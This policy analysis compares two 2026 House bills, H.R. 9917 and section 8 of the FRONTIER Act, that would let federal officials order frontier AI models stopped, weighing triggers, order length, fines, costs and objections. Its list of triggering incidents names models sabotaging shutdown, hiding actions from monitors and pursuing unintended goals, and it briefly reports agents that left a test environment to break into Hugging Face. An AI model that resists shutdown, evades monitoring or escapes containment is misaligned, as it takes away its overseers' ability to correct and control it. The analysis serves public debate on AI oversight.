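On 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the federal government order a company to stop a frontier model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would also require companies to keep the means to shut their models down. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, a much longer AI safety bill that provides for emergency orders in Section 8.

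The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), both as introduced.

| | H.R. 9917 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Models | Computing power used in development would cost over $100 million | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
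| Companies | Those that offer the model to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Any that has trained, or started to train, such a model |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| What an order can stop | User access, inference or the whole model | Development, deployment or internal use |
| Length of an order | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
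| Highest fine for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |
| Longest prison term | None | 10 years |

### Which companies would have to prepare

Only H.R. 9917 expressly creates an ongoing cost for shutdown. A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The list doesn't mention training, so the bill appears to require less than a full shutdown. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to issue the detailed rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down, so companies might have to start building these capabilities before they saw the standards.

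H.R. 9917 covers companies that run a model as well as those that trained it. Amazon runs other developers' models in accounts that those developers cannot enter, and it would need its own shutdown switch if it earned enough revenue from those models. California's 2024 bill left the shutdown of copies run by other companies to private contracts. Under H.R. 9917, however, several companies would pay to prepare to shut down the same model. The bill also doesn't explain how to count revenue when a model is one feature of a larger product, such as an office suite.

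Because the revenue test is based on the previous year, a new company could release a dangerous model without having to prepare. An order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could reach that company, since the section has no minimum revenue, but the Act doesn't explicitly require developers to keep a shutdown switch. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework that includes incident response, and have an outside audit every year. A developer could meet those requirements and still find out during an emergency that its switch didn't work, as OpenAI did in September.

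The bills also differ in how their thresholds could be updated. Under one, Homeland Security would redefine the covered companies and models every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If better training methods produced dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

H.R. 9917 requires a company to be able to stop inference of its model, with no exception for copies outside its control. This could restart an argument about open-weight models that California's legislature had settled. If the requirement is read literally, a company that sold hosted access to a model and also published the weights could not comply. Homeland Security could probably fix this by rule, because it would have to consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions.

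### What would trigger an order

A covered incident under H.R. 9917 can be any of the following:

- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with it;
- a model hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- loss of control, meaning that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

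Only the first requires a minimum level of harm. If a model hid a single action from a monitor, that would meet the definition, and its developer would have to report the incident within 15 days. The government's response would have to be proportionate, so most such reports should not lead to a shutdown. Still, a developer that monitors its models closely would find more incidents and so risk more orders.

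Lieu's bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began during such a test. The government could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI's agents had left that environment. A court might accept that argument, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing."

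*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the July break-in and the withdrawal of Fable 5. The bill fits the withdrawal even less well than the break-in, because there was no public evidence that Fable 5 had resisted shutdown, hidden anything or caused serious damage.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before any harm occurred. To issue a first, provisional order, the Commerce Secretary would need only a preliminary determination that a catastrophic risk was present or impending. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping with certain weapons,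 acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control.

Acting early should make a shutdown more likely to work, but it will also produce more false alarms. The first break-even example illustrates this trade-off with invented figures. It assumes that an emergency has a 1% chance of happening each year, that failing to stop the model in time would cause $50 billion of harm, and that waiting for an incident cuts the chance of stopping it in time from 50% to 25%. Waiting therefore costs an average of $125 million a year. At $200 million per false alarm, the power to act early is worth having unless it adds more than about six false alarms a decade.

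### How long an order could last

A provisional order under FRONTIER would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, after which the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift an order.

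A shutdown order under H.R. 9917 has no end date, and the bill has no procedure for deciding when a model is safe to restore. This could be expensive, since settling the terms of Fable 5's return took far longer than the technical work of restoring it. Fixed review dates would help customers decide whether to wait for the model or build a substitute.

H.R. 9917 gives companies broader appeal rights in one respect. A company could appeal immediately to the federal appeals court in Washington, and would have 60 days to do so. It would also have 48 hours from the order to ask Homeland Security to reconsider. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused.

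The FRONTIER Act would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The developer could have an expedited hearing at the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. But the department would be judging its own decision, and could take 30 days to do so.

Under the bill, a mistaken provisional order could keep a model offline for the full 45 days. If the model earned $20 million a day more than its fallback, as in an earlier invented example, the developer would lose $900 million. If each activation cost $900 million instead of $200 million in the first break-even calculation, the break-even chance of an emergency would rise from 0.28% to 0.58% a year. Preparing for shutdown could still be well worth the money, but a faster hearing would improve the bill at little cost.

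### Where H.R. 9917 takes account of cost

H.R. 9917 addresses the disruption and expense of stopping a model in four places. When writing the shutdown rules, Homeland Security would have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, cutting its computing power or disabling one capability. It would also have to consider moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. When deciding which companies to cover, it would have to consider whether compliance costs might unduly burden small businesses.

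In each case the department's only duty is to consider the matter when it writes rules. An actual order must instead be proportionate "to the nature and immediacy of such incident", and the bill does not mention the harm that the order itself might do. The Secretary could comply with the law without asking which hospitals would lose the model. A short amendment could require the Secretary to weigh the disruption whenever the emergency left time for it.

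The transfer to an earlier version is the most useful of these measures because it reduces the loss instead of moving it to someone else. It need not be very expensive for a developer with an older hosted model, since the chips that ran the stopped model become available. Most of the cost comes from maintaining the older model and testing it on customers' tasks. However, the developer can't build a backup system inside a hospital, and the bill doesn't specify who would.

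The small-business factor would matter mainly if the department lowered the thresholds, because few small firms earn $500 million a year from a single technology. It also covers only the cost of complying with the law, so the losses of a ten-person firm whose product stopped working because of an order would not count.

### Who would pay for the disruption

Neither H.R. 9917 nor section 8 provides compensation. The developer would lose sales, and its customers would bear their own losses unless their contracts gave them refunds or credits. The same would be true if a shutdown order turned out to be a mistake.

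Some provisions would limit the damage. H.R. 9917 requires the company to tell users, as far as practicable, about an order and its effect on them, though it does not provide for advance warning. The company must also preserve the model's weights, so it could restore the model after a false alarm without retraining it.

The FRONTIER Act would allow narrower orders, which could cover particular users, purposes or channels of access, or apply only while certain safeguards were missing. In June 2026, such an order might have barred Fable 5 from security work until Anthropic had a better classifier, and left everything else running. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the Secretary decided there was no time.

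Other parts of section 8 would make an order more expensive. Unless the Secretary chose otherwise, the order would cover every modified version of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. Developers often use one model to help train the next, so an order against a current product could also delay its successor, as OpenAI's pauses may have done.

### When a fine would cost less than obeying

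The largest fine under H.R. 9917 is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A developer that earned more than that from one model, and would lose all of it in a shutdown, would lose more money by obeying a shutdown order than by paying the fine. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly $180 million a day, nine times the maximum fine, although that came from all its models.

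The comparison depends on how many customers would move to the developer's other models.

| Share of revenue that moves to the developer's other models | Yearly revenue from the model above which obeying costs more than the fine |
| --- | --- |
| None | $7.3 billion |
| Half | $14.6 billion |
| 80% | $36.5 billion |

These thresholds are somewhat too low, because stopping a model also saves the cost of running it. The length of the order makes little difference, since the fine and the lost sales both grow by the day. The fines in the bill are maximums, and the department could impose one only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

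A flat maximum fine is hardest on the smallest companies. For one that earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, the largest fine equals nearly 15 days of revenue. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would deter large and small firms more evenly.

In practice, a large company could not expect to pay the penalty and carry on. Homeland Security could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order compliance. A company that defied the order would be in contempt, and judges can increase contempt fines and jail the people responsible. Its cloud partners would probably also want to stop running the model.

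The FRONTIER Act has a lower daily fine, equal to $3.65 billion a year for a single continuing violation, but its other sanctions are stronger. A court would have to order compliance once the Attorney General showed that someone had violated an emergency order or was about to. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed others to break it, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Executives can't treat a prison sentence as a business expense, as they can a fine. Anthropic's conduct in June fits this pattern, since it let an informal deadline given by phone pass, then withdrew Fable 5 within hours of a letter threatening criminal charges. But this is only one case, and the letter, unlike the call, was also a formal legal order.

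The fine for failing to keep a shutdown capability suits its purpose better. At $2 million a day, it would exceed the hypothetical standing cost of $50 million a year after 25 days, so building the switch would clearly be cheaper than going without one. Companies would have 30 days after discovering a minor violation or technical defect to correct it, which should make them less afraid to test the switch and find faults.

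### Objections to a federal shutdown power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a legal minimum would become the standard everyone aims for. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies satisfying the government instead of competing to be safer. H.R. 9917 is open to this criticism because it sets no maximum stop time, so a company whose switch took six hours might comply as fully as one whose switch took 35 seconds.

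Darren Guccione of Keeper Security sees the baseline as an advantage. He told ITPro that a kill switch wouldn't make AI secure by itself, but that customers could rely on controls they can check instead of on a supplier's assurances. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids a single standard. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, large developers would need certification only for following a framework they had chosen, while outside verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' practices were adequate. Guccione's argument is stronger for now, because companies can hardly compete on a capability that customers can't inspect. Thierer's point would become stronger if the rules stayed the same while the technology changed.

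Thierer also calls a government-mandated switch over an information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it, and he raises the constitutional protection of free speech. A 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly over such concerns, according to Reason. The sponsors reply that the government already shuts models down without a suitable law. Lieu's office wrote that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic, and Lieu wants clear authority and a clear process instead. Under H.R. 9917, a company that receives a shutdown order would carry it out itself, since the bill gives Homeland Security no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

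This reply works better for the FRONTIER Act than for H.R. 9917, which would add a new power and leave the old ones in place. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But a future Commerce Secretary could still give a different reason, as the Secretary did in a June letter that cited the danger of foreign military intelligence getting the models. The fear that officials would misuse a shutdown power is reasonable, given the August ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic.

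The same clause creates a conflict between the two bills. If Congress passed both unchanged, a Homeland Security order based on imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable, because H.R. 9917 does not refer to section 8. The confusion would delay the response to an emergency. It also gives some support to *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), which finds it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Each bill names the official in charge, but H.R. 9917 is vague about internal use and about what counts as a "high-stakes context", one of its examples of losing control.

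Security executives are more worried about disruption. Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that work could stop overnight if a model disappeared, and that a switch could do economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point doubts that a switch would reach everything, because AI now runs on phones, laptops and many kinds of network.

The sponsors' answer is the graduated response, which should keep full shutdowns rare but depends on officials knowing which smaller measure will work. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that officials would have to find out where an incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention. Blocking one internet address may be enough to stop a criminal who is using a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped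 without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. An agency without this information would tend to choose the broadest option, which is also the most expensive.

Barlet expects clear rules to encourage the use of AI in the long run, since uncertainty deters companies more than regulation does. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, argues similarly for H.R. 9917. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in Lieu's announcement, predicting that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and enter riskier markets. Thierer instead expects American firms to fall behind because US law doesn't govern Chinese systems. Neither side offers figures. The text of H.R. 9917 has no exemption for foreign companies, so a Chinese developer with enough hosted sales would have to comply. Applying the bill to models downloaded from that developer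 would still be harder.

### Emergency buttons and the European power

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and make the developer responsible for deciding when to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the committee as a further delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September.

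Kennedy's approach rules out a mistaken or malicious government order under the bill. But it requires companies to pay the ongoing cost of maintaining the switch without changing their reasons for hesitating to use it. Paul's objection is a good argument for thresholds like those in H.R. 9917, which would exempt most medical software not sold by a very large company.

Another bipartisan proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals with agents that can move from one model to another. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would have a federal standards agency write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. That could help responders find an agent's harness, which a shutdown switch on any single model would not reach.

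The European Union already has a shutdown power. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to order a company to limit the availability of a general-purpose model in the EU, take it off the market or recall it. The Next Web reported in September that it was unknown whether the Commission had used the power, because the AI Office, which oversees such models, publishes nothing about it.

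An order under Article 93 of the AI Act restricts access to the EU market, so the model could keep running for customers elsewhere. Such an order would cost the developer less than a worldwide shutdown, but it would be less effective against a model that is dangerous wherever it runs. Some users would presumably get around a block with VPNs, as Italians did in 2023, and a recall would not remove weights that had already been downloaded. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover for ignoring such an order, so the maximum fine rises with the company's size, unlike the daily fines in the American bills.

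### Where the bills stood in December 2026

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Science Committee was also due to consider parts of it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

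The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu opposes federal rules that prevent states from going further. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary under which more protective state laws would survive, but a week later there was still no matching bill text.

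Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Lieu will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present. In September, President Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Any shutdown law may therefore need either his agreement or a good number of Republican votes.

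No official estimate of either bill's cost appears to exist. The Congressional Budget Office normally prepares one after a committee approves a bill. It also assesses whether the bill would cost private companies more than a set amount, currently a little over $200 million a year. Five companies with the hypothetical standing cost of $50 million each would exceed that. Such an estimate would probably not quantify what customers would lose if the government gave an order.
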